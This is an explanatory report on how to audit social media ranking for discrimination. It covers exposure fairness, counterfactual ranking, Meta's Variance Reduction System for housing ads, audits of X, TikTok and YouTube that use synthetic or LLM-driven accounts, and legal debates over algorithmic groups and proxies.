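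The merit standard resembles a lender's defence that its model predicts repayment. A lender eventually learns who repaid, but a feed has no comparable record of which posts deserved attention. The obvious measure of merit is predicted engagement, which is the quantity suspected of causing harm. If a post that mocks a rival party gets twice as many replies as a calm one, the merit standard entitles it to twice the exposure. Users' prejudice can also affect the score. Singh and Joachims point out that the men's 0.03 advantage could come from 3% of employers being biased against women, and their method does not correct for this.

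### One feed or many

No single order of the six candidates gives both groups equal exposure. The closest puts one group in positions 1, 5 and 6, which gives the groups mean exposures of 0.58 and 0.52. Singh and Joachims therefore calculate a set of orders and the probability of showing each one, so that exposure is fair on average. They contrast this with work by Biega and colleagues, who generate a series of rankings and make each item's total exposure over the series proportional to its relevance.

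One feed is rarely enough evidence for an auditor, because two equally good posts can't both be first. If the ranker puts each first half the time, each averages an exposure of 0.82, but in any one feed the first post gets 1 and the second gets 0.63. The auditor therefore has to collect many feeds and add up the exposure. Posts also go out of date quickly, so the auditor usually has to total exposure by author, since an author's later posts can make up for low exposure on earlier ones.

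Adding up each author's exposure across readers can also hide differences between those readers. Suppose a ranker puts Black authors first for Black readers and last for White readers, and does the reverse with White authors. If the two audiences are the same size, every author's total is the same, even though the feed has separated readers by race. To detect this, an auditor has to break the totals down by reader as well as by author.

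### Counterfactually fair ranking

To ask whether a particular post would have ranked higher if its author had belonged to another group, Yang, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2020), in *Causal intersectionality for fair ranking*, extend counterfactual fairness, the causal test from the lending literature. A ranking is counterfactually fair if, for every position k and every alternative value a′ of the protected traits,

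P(rank(Y_{A←a}(U)) = k | X = x, A = a) = P(rank(Y_{A←a′}(U)) = k | X = x, A = a)

Y is the score that determines the order, and the other symbols keep their earlier meanings. Changing the traits and everything they affect must leave the chance of each position unchanged. The symbol A can cover several traits at once, which matters because a top ten can contain the right share of women and the right share of Black people but no Black women.

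Yang and colleagues produce such a ranking by fitting a causal model, using it to recalculate every candidate's score as if all belonged to one reference group, and sorting the results. The ranking depends on which effects of the trait are judged legitimate. One of their test cases is a moving company that hires people partly for their lifting ability. In a simplified version with two applicants of the same race, lifting ability is 1 point higher for men on average, and the score is 0.8 times lifting ability plus 0.12 for being a man. The woman has an ability of 0.5 and the man has 1.3.

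| Method | Woman's score | Man's score | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 0.40 | 1.16 | Man |
| Recalculated, lifting ability kept | 0.40 | 1.04 | Man |
| Recalculated, lifting ability adjusted too | 0.40 | 0.24 | Woman |

If the company may consider lifting ability, the auditor removes only the direct bonus for men. Otherwise the auditor also subtracts the man's average advantage of 1 point, which leaves him with 0.3 and reverses the order. The same question applies to follower counts in a feed. A platform might call them a fair sign of quality, while a critic might say that past discrimination helped to produce them.

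Yang and colleagues prove that their procedure gives counterfactually fair rankings if the causal model is correct and the data are sufficient to estimate it. Their examples needed only a few variables. A model of how an author's race affects topic, style, followers and replies would be much harder to defend.

### When one post rises, others fall

Statisticians call it interference when changing one unit affects the outcomes of others. It is unavoidable in a ranking. If the sixth candidate's score rose from 0.77 to 0.83, she would move to first place and gain 0.64 of exposure. The other five would each drop one place and together lose 0.64.

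Testing people one at a time can give the wrong total in a ranking, because moving one person up pushes others down. It is reasonable for loans when a bank has enough money to reverse one unfair refusal without affecting anyone else. Suppose the six scores in the job example include a hidden penalty of 0.045 for each woman, and an auditor removes it for one woman at a time while leaving it in place for the other two. The first two women would each move to first place in their own test, and the third would move to second, for an average gain of 0.49. Removing the penalty for all three at once puts them in positions 1, 2 and 4, and the average gain is 0.30.

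Both figures are correct. The larger is what one woman would gain by appearing to be a man while other women still carried the penalty, and the smaller is what women would gain if the platform removed the penalty for all of them. Yang and colleagues' procedure addresses the second case because it moves everyone to the reference group before sorting. It requires all the competing candidates and their scores, which outsiders seldom have.

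The effect of a change also depends on the other scores in the pool. A bonus of 0.005 would not change anyone's rank in the job example, where neighbouring scores are 0.01 apart, but it could lift a post past dozens of others in a crowded feed. An audit can therefore find no change in rank even when the score depends on the trait.

### Meta's Variance Reduction System

The fullest attempt to enforce a group fairness standard on a social media ranker concerned housing advertisements. The standard protected the people who see ads, whereas the job example concerned the people being ranked. In June 2022 the US Justice Department sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, the complaint challenged targeting by protected traits, a tool that found users similar to an advertiser's existing audience, and the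 algorithms that chose which targeted users received an ad. Those algorithms could skew an audience even if the advertiser had targeted everyone.

Meta settled and paid a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum. It also stopped using the similar-audience tool for housing ads and agreed to build what it called the Variance Reduction System (VRS). For each ad, the system compares the users who were shown it (the actual audience) with all users who fit the advertiser's criteria and have seen at least one ad of any kind in the past 30 days (the eligible audience).

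The comparison uses impressions, meaning individual showings of an ad. A group's eligible ratio is its share of all ad impressions that the eligible audience received in the past 30 days, and its delivery ratio is its share of this ad's impressions. The gap between them, which Meta calls variance, is

variance = ½ × Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

with the sum taken over the groups. If men and women each account for 50% of eligible impressions but the ad's impressions go 40% to men and 60% to women, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 10%. Moving a tenth of the impressions from women to men would remove it. Users report their own sex. For race, Meta applies BISG, the surname-and-address method that lenders use, and adds random noise to the counts to protect privacy.

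Meta and the Justice Department agreed on the share of housing ads that had to stay within each limit, as Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) report in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*.

| Limit on variance | Ads with at least 300 impressions | Ads with at least 1,000 impressions |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 90.2% | 91.7% |
| Sex, 5% | 78.3% | 84.5% |
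| Estimated race, 10% | 80.1% | 81.0% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 56.8% | 61.0% |

The targets are lower for small ads, and chance may be one reason. If each of 300 impressions were equally likely to go to a man or a woman, about 8% of ads would exceed the 5% limit even if the system had no bias.

*Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) explains how Meta changes a housing ad's audience. Ads compete in an auction for each space in a user's feed, and VRS applies a multiplier that raises or lowers the housing ad's bid, making it more or less likely to win. The model that chooses whether to raise or lower the bid doesn't receive the user's race or sex. It receives a numerical summary of the user, learned from clicks on ads, and the direction in which the ad's audience is currently skewed. *On the Societal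 Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) argues that if the system works, the result is no different from using the traits directly. Lenders who keep race data away from their modellers might well consider such a design too risky.

In Meta's own two-week experiment, the share of ads over the 10% limit fell by 76% for sex and 54% for race compared with a control group. Guidehouse, a consulting firm that Meta paid and the Justice Department approved, then checked compliance every four months. It recomputed the variance of each housing ad and reviewed how Meta sampled audiences and estimated race. In *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023), Meta announced that the system had passed the first two reviews. But Guidehouse worked from aggregated data that Meta supplied and ran no ads of its own, so it had limited means of checking those data.

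Imana and colleagues ran the first independent test. They bought pairs of identical ads and declared one of each pair to be a housing ad, which switched VRS on. The ads were actually for things like hair products, golf and universities, because declaring a real housing ad as something else would have broken Meta's rules. Each ad had a $20 budget and ran for a day, with an audience drawn from 30,000 North Carolina voters, balanced by race and sex. They made 36 comparisons, half for race and half for sex.

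Without VRS, the variance for race was above 10% in all 18 cases. With it, the variance was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. For sex, even without VRS, the variance was under 5% in 15 of 18 cases. Outsiders can't see the eligible ratio, so the researchers estimated it from the average audience of the ads with VRS on. Those ads were bound to look close to their own average. The test is good evidence that VRS pulls different ads towards the same audience, but weaker evidence that this audience is the one the settlement called for.

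Ads with VRS were delivered more fairly, but on average they reached 9.82% fewer users and cost 12.02% more per user reached. Without VRS, the hair-product ad went disproportionately to Black users and women. Adding VRS reduced exposure for both groups in the comparison in four of six cases, so the gap shrank partly because the better-served group lost more. The loss of reach was avoidable, since splitting the same budget equally among four groups defined by race and sex reached more people at a lower cost.

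The settlement's metric allowed this. Variance is calculated from impressions, so an ad shown once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman counts as perfectly balanced. The targets also give every ad the same weight, however many impressions it gets. In a sample of 32,867 political ads, the largest 19% had 78.9% of the impressions. If housing ads follow a similar pattern, Meta could meet the 81% target for race while leaving most impressions uncorrected. Imana and colleagues present this as a loophole and have no evidence that Meta used it.

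Meta extended VRS voluntarily to US job and credit ads in 2023, but without the settlement's targets. When the researchers labelled the hair-product ad as a housing ad, 43–44% of its audience was Black. When they labelled it as a job or credit ad, the share was 55–60%, close to the 60–65% without VRS. This comparison used one ad and three audiences, but it suggests that the legal targets mattered more than the technology.

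Court oversight was due to run until 27 June 2026. The Justice Department's web page on the case lists five compliance reports, the last updated in December 2024. In April 2025, an executive order told agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority, according to Harvard Law School. Judges also granted the department's requests to end settlements with five mortgage lenders early, as National Mortgage News reported in *DOJ quietly axes more redlining settlements with lenders*. No such request had been filed in the Meta case as of November 2025. Neither Meta nor the department appears to have said publicly whether VRS has kept running since the term ended, or to what standard. The job and credit results give reason to doubt that Meta would keep to the same targets voluntarily.

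### Why a feed is harder than an ad

VRS depends on a baseline that the ranker didn't create. Timmaraju and colleagues chose the eligible audience partly because it comes from the advertiser's targeting and doesn't depend on the ranking algorithm. A post has no such list of intended readers. Its author's followers are the nearest equivalent, but the platform's past recommendations influenced who follows whom. If a feed has shown women's posts less often for years, women will have fewer followers, and an audit that uses followers as the baseline may find nothing wrong.

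A fair audience is also easier to define for a housing ad than for a post. The law treats housing as an opportunity that should be open to everyone regardless of race or sex, so a balanced audience is a sensible target. But people have good reasons to read different posts, and a post in Spanish with mostly Hispanic readers isn't a sign of discrimination. VRS would also be hard to apply to posts in practice. The settlement covered only ads with at least 300 impressions, and VRS took a few hours to have an effect in the independent test. Many posts never get 300 views, and others are out of date by the time a correction could start.

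Even a perfect version of VRS for posts would have the same limitation as the lending tests. It would miss a preference for arousing or divisive posts if that preference affected every group equally.

| Step in a lending audit | Version for a feed | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Record who was approved | Add up the exposure of each author's posts over many feeds | A definite outcome, since exposure depends on an assumed or estimated attention curve |
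| Estimate applicants' race from name and address | Estimate the race of authors or readers | Reliable names and addresses for many accounts |
| Compare approval rates | Compare mean exposure, or compare actual with eligible readers | Independent outcomes, and a baseline that the ranker didn't shape |
| Control for creditworthiness | Compare exposure in proportion to merit | A measure of merit separate from predicted engagement |
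| Justify the gap by predicting repayment | Justify it by showing that users value the posts | A later outcome, like default, that can prove the prediction wrong |
| Change one applicant's race | Recalculate every author's score for one reference group, then sort again | A test of one person that leaves everyone else's result unchanged |
| Search for a less discriminatory model | Try other rankings and compare both exposure and value to users | An agreed measure of how well the model does its job |

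## Testing a feed with synthetic accounts that differ in one attribute

Outside researchers can test how a platform responds to a reader's attributes by opening two synthetic accounts that differ in only one attribute, such as date of birth, and comparing what the platform shows each one. If both accounts behave in the same way, a consistent difference between their feeds has to come from the platform's response to that attribute. Outsiders can rarely run the same kind of test on authors, because they would need to change an attribute such as an author's race and rerun the platform's ranking. Testing readers also avoids the interference that arises when authors compete for places in one feed.

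Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026), in *The DSA's Blind Spot*, used pairs of accounts to study how TikTok advertises to minors. The accounts in each pair had the same interests, gender and location, but one gave a minor's age and the other an adult's. In ten days, three pairs collected 7,095 videos, 1,346 of which contained some form of advertising. The minors' accounts saw few of the ads that companies buy from TikTok, and those ads showed no sign of being matched to the minors' interests, a practice EU law forbids. But the law's definition of advertisements excludes promotional videos by influencers and brands. Those videos matched the minors' interests 5 to 8 times as strongly as bought ads matched the adults' interests.

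Three pairs is a very small sample, because accounts that behave identically can still see different videos. Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, ran two accounts side by side with the same settings and actions. On average, a video in one feed shared only about 10% of its hashtags with a video in the other, compared with about 20% for two videos in the same feed. An auditor who compared one young account with one old account would find a large difference even if TikTok ignored age. Auditors can avoid this error by running many copies of each account and comparing averages.

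### Fixing the rule, not the history

An auditor testing a loan model can change one field on the form and hold the others constant. On a feed, two accounts with the same tastes soon have different histories, because the feed responds to what an account has done, which depends on what the feed has already shown it. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) instead hold constant the rule by which an account reacts to posts, which they call its policy.

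Let S be a signal that the platform can see or infer, such as age, π the policy, and Y the outcome, such as the share of toxic posts an account sees. The effect of changing the signal from s₀ to s₁ is

Δ_π(s₁, s₀) = E[Y | S = s₁, π] − E[Y | S = s₀, π]

E stands for the average over all the histories that could develop. The effect includes any feedback. If X shows an older account a few more angry posts, and X then shows it still more because the account opened them, the whole increase counts.

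Most audits let behaviour vary along with the attribute, so they measure

E[Y | S = s₁, π₁] − E[Y | S = s₀, π₀]

This happens with volunteers, because older and younger people read different things. It also happens when researchers write a different script for each type of user. Suppose four feeds have the following shares of divisive posts.

| Age on profile | Rarely opens political posts | Often opens political posts |
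|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10% | 16% |
| 55 | 11% | 17% |

If the younger account rarely opens political posts and the older one often does, their feeds differ by 7 percentage points. Only 1 point comes from the age on the profile, and the other 6 come from behaviour. The 7-point gap may accurately describe what younger and older people see, but it is poor evidence that the platform treats people differently because of their age.

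If two accounts state different ages but follow the same browsing policy, the test can miss ranking based on age. A platform that ignores the stated age and guesses it from what people read will guess the same age for both accounts, so the test will find no difference.

### Fourteen personas on X

Morosini and colleagues wrote 14 personas, each with an age, gender, city, race and level of education drawn from US population data. Each persona also had one of the Pew Research Center's nine political types, which group Americans by their values. OpenAI's GPT-4o received the persona's description and one post at a time, then chose whether to ignore the post, like it, follow its author or read the replies.

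The plan was to run 80 accounts per persona. Twenty would have a profile that matched the persona, and three other groups of 20 would each differ from it in one attribute, either age, gender or location. X could get the age from the date of birth given at registration and infer gender from the display name and location from the internet address. The persona description given to GPT-4o stayed the same, so an account whose profile gave an age of 65 could still behave like a 35-year-old.

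The study planned 1,120 accounts, 20 per group, but 294 failed verification at registration, leaving 826, or about 15 per group. These accounts ran between 5 November 2024, the day of the US presidential election, and 28 November, and were active for 13 days on average. Each split its sessions equally between the ranked and chronological feeds. Together they recorded more than 200,000 exposures to posts.

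A standard classifier identified toxic posts, and a language model identified political and divisive ones. The researchers checked the language model against 200 tweets they had labelled by hand. The paper calls a post "polarizing" if it distinguishes between social groups and sets them in moral conflict, which is close to what "divisive" means here. The table gives amplification relative to the chronological feed. An asterisk means the 95% confidence interval includes zero.

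| Kind of post | Share of chronological feed | Amplification, all accounts | Left-leaning accounts | Right-leaning accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% | +80.3% | −4.0%* |
| Divisive | 14.0% | +32.3% | +36.9% | +25.8% |
| Political | 38.0% | +14.2% | +18.1% | +8.7% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1%* | −1.4%* | −17.0% |
| By authors with many followers | 64.5% | +3.4%* | −11.0% | +38.4% |

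The ranked feed had about 1.5 more toxic posts and 4.5 more divisive posts per 100 than the unranked feed. Each account saw both feeds, but the ranked one also includes posts from people the account doesn't follow, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of ranking. X also had some influence on the unranked feed, because the agents chose whom to follow from X's suggestions before the experiment and together followed only 13 more authors during it.

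X amplified right-leaning posts by similar amounts for both political groups, which suggests a general tilt to the right rather than an attempt to match users' tastes. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* used 120 synthetic accounts on X during the same election and found that right-leaning accounts benefited most from exposure outside users' own networks, according to *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025). The Republicans had just won, and their supporters may have been posting and reacting more than usual, so neither result shows that X favours the right at other times.

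The contrast in toxic posts is the largest in the study apart from chance, but it is harder to interpret. Political leaning is part of the persona, so left-leaning and right-leaning accounts also behave differently, which makes this the second kind of comparison described above. Left-leaning agents may have opened the replies to more hostile posts. Right-leaning agents may also have followed more toxic authors from the start, which would raise their baseline and leave less room for an increase. The comparison uses eight left-leaning personas and six right-leaning ones.

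The researchers set each persona's politics before the feed showed it any posts. This avoids a common problem in studies of real people, where researchers often infer users' politics from what they like or share, which the feed has already influenced.

### How opposite effects cancel

For each account on each day, Morosini and colleagues subtracted each kind of post's share in the chronological feed from its share in the ranked feed. They then estimated how this difference, which they call lift, changed with the persona's age, gender and location. The averages across all personas were mostly close to zero. Of 18 effects (three attributes for each of six kinds of post), two were statistically significant at the 5% level. An older profile raised the lift of toxic posts by 0.8 percentage points, and a location in a more urban state lowered the lift of divisive posts by 1.6 points. Chance alone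 would produce about one such result in 18 tests, and neither effect remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

These averages don't rule out effects large enough to matter. The confidence interval for the effect of a male profile on the lift of divisive posts runs from −2.1 to +0.7 points. The baseline lift was 4.2 points, so the data are compatible with a reduction by half.

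The average effect can also be near zero because effects in opposite directions cancel. Suppose that making a profile older changes the lift of divisive posts by +3, −3, +2 and −2 points for four personas, and that each estimate has a standard error of 1 point. The average is zero, with a standard error of 0.5, so an auditor who looked only at the average would find no effect. A joint test divides each effect by its standard error and squares the result, so opposite signs can't cancel. The squares here are 9, 9, 4 and 4, with a mean of 6.5. If age had no effect on any persona, the mean would be about 1.

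Morosini and colleagues ran a joint test for each of the six kinds of post, with each test covering 42 effects (three attributes for each of 14 personas). All six tests rejected the hypothesis that the attributes had no effect for any persona. The test statistics ranged from 1.49 for divisive posts to 2.02 for left-leaning ones, where about 1 would be expected if there were no effects. A uniform nonzero effect could also lead to rejection, but it should have shown up in the averages, so the researchers conclude that effects differ between personas.

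It's less clear which personas X treated differently. Of the 252 individual effects, 26 were significant at the 5% level, but chance alone would produce about 13. Perhaps half of the 26 are false positives, and the data can't show which ones, so the researchers call this part of the analysis exploratory.

The variation could also have arisen because each persona received its own version of each change. One profile went from the 18–29 age group to 65 or over, while another went only from 18–29 to 30–49. One location moved from Louisiana to New York, and another stayed within California. Even if X responded to age and location in the same way for everyone, changes of such different sizes could have different effects. The evidence from gender is easier to interpret, since every persona switched between male and female. Gender accounted for much of the variation in left-leaning and divisive posts.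 To separate the two explanations for age and location, researchers would have to give several personas the same change.

### Two audits of TikTok

Older designs mostly use scripts, which make an account's behaviour easy to describe and repeat. In *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) varied the political content that accounts had watched. They set up 21 new accounts a week for 27 weeks in New York, Texas and Georgia. Each account first watched up to 400 videos from channels aligned with one party, then spent six days watching whatever TikTok recommended. Of 567 attempted runs, 323 were usable and produced more than 280,000 recommendations.

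Accounts that started with Republican videos received about 11.5% more content from their own side than accounts that started with Democratic videos. The Democratic accounts saw about 7.5% more content from the other side, most of it attacking Democrats. *Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives*, the team's own description of the project, reports that anti-Democratic videos made up 14.2% of what Democratic accounts saw, while anti-Republican videos made up 5.8% of what Republican accounts saw.

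This is good evidence that the two sets of accounts had different experiences, but their starting histories differed in more than the party of the videos. Although the team matched channels by followers and likes, the Republican ones were more often independent creators and the Democratic ones more often officeholders, so TikTok may have responded partly to style. The team also built 48 models to test whether likes, comments, shares and follower counts could explain the imbalance, and none fully explained it. But outsiders can't see how long people watch each video, and Mosnar and colleagues found that watching affected TikTok's recommendations more than liking or following did. A ranker that treated both parties alike could still favour Republican videos if people watched them for longer.

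*Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (Pecher, Tuna and colleagues, 2026) later found a tilt in the other direction. The audit ran 68 accounts with interests in US politics, vaccines, climate change or the flat-earth theory. A language model judged whether each video matched the account's interest and stance. The account then watched, liked and bookmarked matching videos and skipped the rest after a second or two. Most accounts also responded to cooking videos as a neutral comparison.

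Thirty-two accounts started with one contested topic and no cooking. Over 15 days, the eight accounts for each topic encountered these numbers of videos about it:

| Topic | Videos seen |
|---|---|
| Climate change | 6 |
| Vaccines | 126 |
| Flat earth | 735 |
| US politics | 5,117 |

Cooking came to dominate the first three sets of feeds, but it never overtook politics. All the accounts followed the same rule, so the difference must come from TikTok or from the supply of videos. The researchers argue that popularity alone can't explain it, because hashtags about vaccines and politics were similarly popular. But hashtag counts don't show how many suitable new videos TikTok could recommend each day.

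Accounts with a single political stance mostly received videos that agreed with them, whichever side they were on. In January 2026 the team added four accounts that responded equally to left-leaning and right-leaning videos. These accounts received mostly left-leaning videos, and the imbalance grew slightly over time. The result doesn't contradict the election audit, because the accounts behaved differently and more than a year had passed. Four accounts are too few to show that the feed generally favors left-leaning videos, and the researchers note that events in the US at the time may have influenced which videos were popular.

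### Separating users' choices from recommendations on YouTube

If an account that follows every recommendation ends up with a partisan feed, this doesn't show that the recommender made anyone's viewing more partisan, because a person might have chosen even more partisan videos without it. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, tested this with the viewing histories of 125 real people, 93 who watched mostly far-right news and 32 who watched mostly centrist news.

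For each person, four automated accounts watched the same 60 videos in the same order. One account then watched the next 60 videos that the person had watched. The others chose from YouTube's recommendations, taking either the first video in the sidebar, a random one from the sidebar or a random one from the homepage. All four had the same history after the first 60 videos, so later differences came from how they chose. The test on X did the reverse, changing the signal and keeping the policy fixed.

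On average, the accounts that relied on recommendations watched less partisan videos than the account that copied the person. The gap was small for centrists and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right content. In a second experiment, accounts with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. Far-right recommendations almost disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos, but a few remained on the homepage after 90.

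The researchers conclude that users' preferences explain most partisan viewing on YouTube, at least since the company changed its recommender in 2019. However, the recorded histories don't measure preference alone, because YouTube had probably recommended some of the videos these people chose. The experiment shows that following recommendations for the next 60 videos would have made a person's viewing more moderate than it actually was. It can't show what the same person would have watched after years without recommendations.

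### Artificial users and new accounts

Replaying real histories gives the YouTube accounts a realistic past. The agents on X had no past. They opened the replies to 57% of the posts they saw, which few people do, liked 6% and ignored 37%. GPT-4o also judged each post without any memory of the previous ones, so the agents couldn't simulate a person getting bored or losing patience after ten angry posts in a row.

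Morosini and colleagues answer that their method needs a policy that stays the same across accounts and is realistic enough for the platform to personalise the feed, but it doesn't need agents to be faithful copies of people. If GPT-4o's behaviour adds 2 percentage points to the share of toxic posts in every account's feed, that increase cancels when the auditor subtracts one group's share from another's.

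The argument works only if those habits have the same effect regardless of the profile. If X uses age differently for accounts that open many replies, the test measures the effect of age only for that unusual kind of user. The study's conclusion makes this a serious concern, because if a signal's effect depends on how the user behaves, results from artificial behaviour may not carry over to people.

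A written persona may also not be enough to make a language model behave like a member of the group it describes. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026) presents evidence against the assumption that such models reproduce the attitudes of human groups and the differences between them. In *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?*, Li, Han and Zhang (2026) studied Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, and found that the agents' descriptions of themselves didn't help predict which forums they would use next. Moltbook is a weaker comparison because its agents didn't need to have any stated content preferences.

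The age of the accounts can also affect the results. The agents on X were active for about two weeks, and the election accounts on TikTok for only six days after their initial training. A platform with little data on a new user may rely more on the stated age or location, so these signals could have less effect on the feed of someone who has used it for years. Results can change even within the first week. In the X study, amplification of divisive posts was 48% on the first day and 33% over the first seven days, then remained stable.

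Findings can also go out of date. In early 2025, Mosnar and colleagues repeated TikTok audits from several years earlier. The older studies had found that following a creator influenced recommendations most, but the new study found that watching had a stronger effect. Part of the difference may be due to how TikTok recorded activity on its website. When the researchers requested the data TikTok held on their accounts, the viewing histories were almost complete, but most of the likes and follows made through the website were missing. An audit could therefore find no effect from likes because TikTok had not recorded them. Pecher and colleagues also used the website, so their accounts may have influenced the feed mainly through what they watched.

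## Why protected groups and proxies often fail for feeds

Researchers knew the age, gender and city of the agents they ran on X because they had chosen them. Real accounts don't come with these labels, and the harm an auditor suspects may have nothing to do with age, gender or city. Auditors of lending assume that they can tell who belongs to which group, that the law protects the groups at risk, and that a lender can find and remove proxies. They also assume that people's traits come before the decision, that a true outcome such as repayment eventually becomes known, and that harm means a difference between groups. These assumptions hold only roughly for loans and often fail for feeds.

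### Missing names and addresses

Lenders can estimate race because every loan application has a surname and a home address. An account on X or TikTok may show only a nickname, a cartoon picture and, at most, a city. Platforms sometimes have more data than the profile shows, and Meta estimated race for its housing ads. Outsiders see only the profile. The estimates also depend on US census data, so auditors can't use them in other countries without adapting them.

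Andrus and Villeneuve (2022), in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness*, note that most fairness techniques need demographic data that practitioners rarely have. They doubt that collecting more data would be enough to overcome discrimination, and warn that collecting it carries its own risks. A platform that asked users for their religion or sexuality to test its feed would hold a file that a hacker or a government could misuse.

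An auditor could study only the accounts with usable names, but those accounts may differ from the rest. Suppose 40% of authors in every racial group use their real names and the rest use nicknames. Black authors get 10% less exposure than White authors among those using real names, and 30% less among those using nicknames. If White authors get the same exposure with or without a real name, Black authors' true shortfall is 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 30% = 22%, but the auditor would report 10%.

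### Groups that the law does not list

The US Fair Housing Act covers race, colour, religion, sex, disability, family status and national origin, but the people most at risk from a feed may be fourteen-year-olds, people in a depressive episode or strong partisans. Other laws protect some of them. For example, EU law bars platforms from targeting paid ads to minors' interests. A long depression may also count as a disability, though three bad weeks after a break-up probably would not.

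When membership in a group lasts only weeks, an audit can also underestimate the gap between that group and other users. Suppose that at any time 100 of 1,000 users are in a depressive episode, and that their feeds contain 30 harmful posts per 100 while everyone else's contain 10. An auditor surveys the users in January and collects their feeds in June. By then only 20 of the original 100 are depressed, along with 80 of the other 900. The users labelled as depressed now see an average of 14 harmful posts per 100, and the rest see about 11.8. The auditor therefore finds a gap of about 2 posts per 100, although the real gap is still 20, because most of the users labelled as depressed no longer are.

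Wachter (2022), in *The Theory of Artificial Immutability*, argues that discrimination law overlooks what she calls algorithmic groups, which are groups of people whom algorithms sort and treat differently. Some have everyday names, such as dog owners, video gamers, gamblers or "sad teens", a category she takes from a press report about Facebook's advertising. Others make no sense to people, such as those defined by a certain pattern of mouse movements. The law protects an algorithmic group only if someone can link it to a protected group, which she says is rarely possible.

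Wachter first tries to fit these groups into existing law and concludes that they don't belong there. The law tends to protect people who share a trait they can't change, a history of oppression or a recognised social identity, and dog owners have none of these. It also treats discrimination as a judgment that one group is worth less than another, and a model makes no such judgment. Finally, a finding of discrimination usually depends on whether another group was treated better, and people grouped by their clicking patterns have no obvious group to be compared with.

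Her own argument starts from the purpose of the law. Most legal scholars, she says, agree that it should secure access to basic goods such as education, work, credit and housing, so that people can plan their lives. A student who knows that a university wants good grades can work for them. A borrower whom a lender marks down for how fast he scrolls through its website can't respond, because he doesn't know the rule. In practice the trait is as fixed as his age, and Wachter calls this artificial immutability. It has five sources:

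- **Opacity:** people don't know what data or criteria the system uses.
- **Vagueness:** they know that something counts, such as their online friends, but not how much or in which direction.
- **Instability:** the criteria change as the model learns.
- **Involuntariness and invisibility:** the system records things people do without thinking, such as eye movements.
- **Lack of a social concept:** no word or idea exists for the group.

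Feeds have all of these features to some degree, but the argument suits loans better. In Wachter's clearest cases, a company keeps people from something they need. But when a teenager's feed fills up with posts about self-harm, the complaint is about what the feed delivers, and equal access to it would not help.

Almost every signal in a ranking model is also opaque and unstable, including the ones that bring a gardener more gardening videos, so the theory doesn't distinguish harmful signals from harmless ones. Wachter doesn't claim that it does, and she leaves open when a company may use artificially immutable traits. On that question she points to her earlier proposal of a "right to reasonable inferences". A company would have to show in advance that its data were an acceptable basis for an inference, that the inference was relevant to the decision and that the method was reliable. People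 could also challenge inferences afterwards.

Some critics oppose protecting algorithmic groups. They argue that race and sex deserve special protection because the same people face disadvantage repeatedly, at school, at work and in housing. Nobody has shown this for gamers or fast scrollers, who may lose from one company's model and gain from another's. These critics think the law should instead protect any individual whom algorithms repeatedly treat badly, whatever the grouping behind it. The two sides disagree about whether losing control over a decision is a wrong in itself or only when it adds to an existing disadvantage. The critics' version is easier to use for auditing, because an auditor can look for individual users whose feeds are persistently bad without listing groups that may change the next time engineers retrain the model.

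*Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025) recommends an open-ended list of protected grounds instead. EU anti-discrimination directives apply only to the grounds they name. The proposed list would give examples and end with a phrase like "or any other ground", as Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights does. Companies could then defend any difference in treatment by showing that it was a necessary and proportionate way to pursue a legitimate aim. The paper gives the example of Dutch insurers that charged drivers more if their flat number included a letter. Under an open-ended list, a driver could challenge this rule without having to prove that it was a proxy for ethnicity.

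Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius accept that companies would be less certain about what the law allows. That uncertainty would be much worse for a feed. An insurer has a limited number of pricing rules and can defend each one, but a personalised feed treats every user differently, based on thousands of past actions. A court would need to pick out the differences that matter, and the obvious way is to ask which of them cause harm.

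### Traits spread through the viewing history

A lender who suspects that one input stands in for race can drop that input and retrain the model. Even in lending this often fails, because a proxy can be a combination of inputs. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius imagine a company finding that 90% of people who drive a certain car, live in a certain postcode and were born between 1981 and 1987 have dark skin, though none of the three facts alone says much about skin colour.

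A feed's main input is a long record of what each user has watched, liked and skipped. Suppose women are twice as likely as men to watch each of five series, and that within each sex these choices are independent. If a platform has equal numbers of men and women, a user who has watched all five is 2⁵ = 32 times as likely to be a woman as a man, a probability of 97%. Deleting one series from the record lowers this only to 94%, and real histories contain thousands of such clues.

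Recommender systems usually compress each user's record into an embedding, a list of numbers that the model learns so that users with similar tastes get similar lists. *Simultaneous Unlearning of Multiple Protected User Attributes From Variational Autoencoder Recommenders* (2024) notes that these lists can encode gender and age even when the system has seen only what people consumed. *Encoded but Exposed* (2026) cites earlier work that inferred users' gender from their ratings after only a small number of users had disclosed theirs. Colorado's draft test for insurers, which looked for variables whose coefficients moved when race was added to the model, would be of little use here because a single number in an embedding has no meaning of its own. An auditor who saw its coefficient move wouldn't know what to remove.

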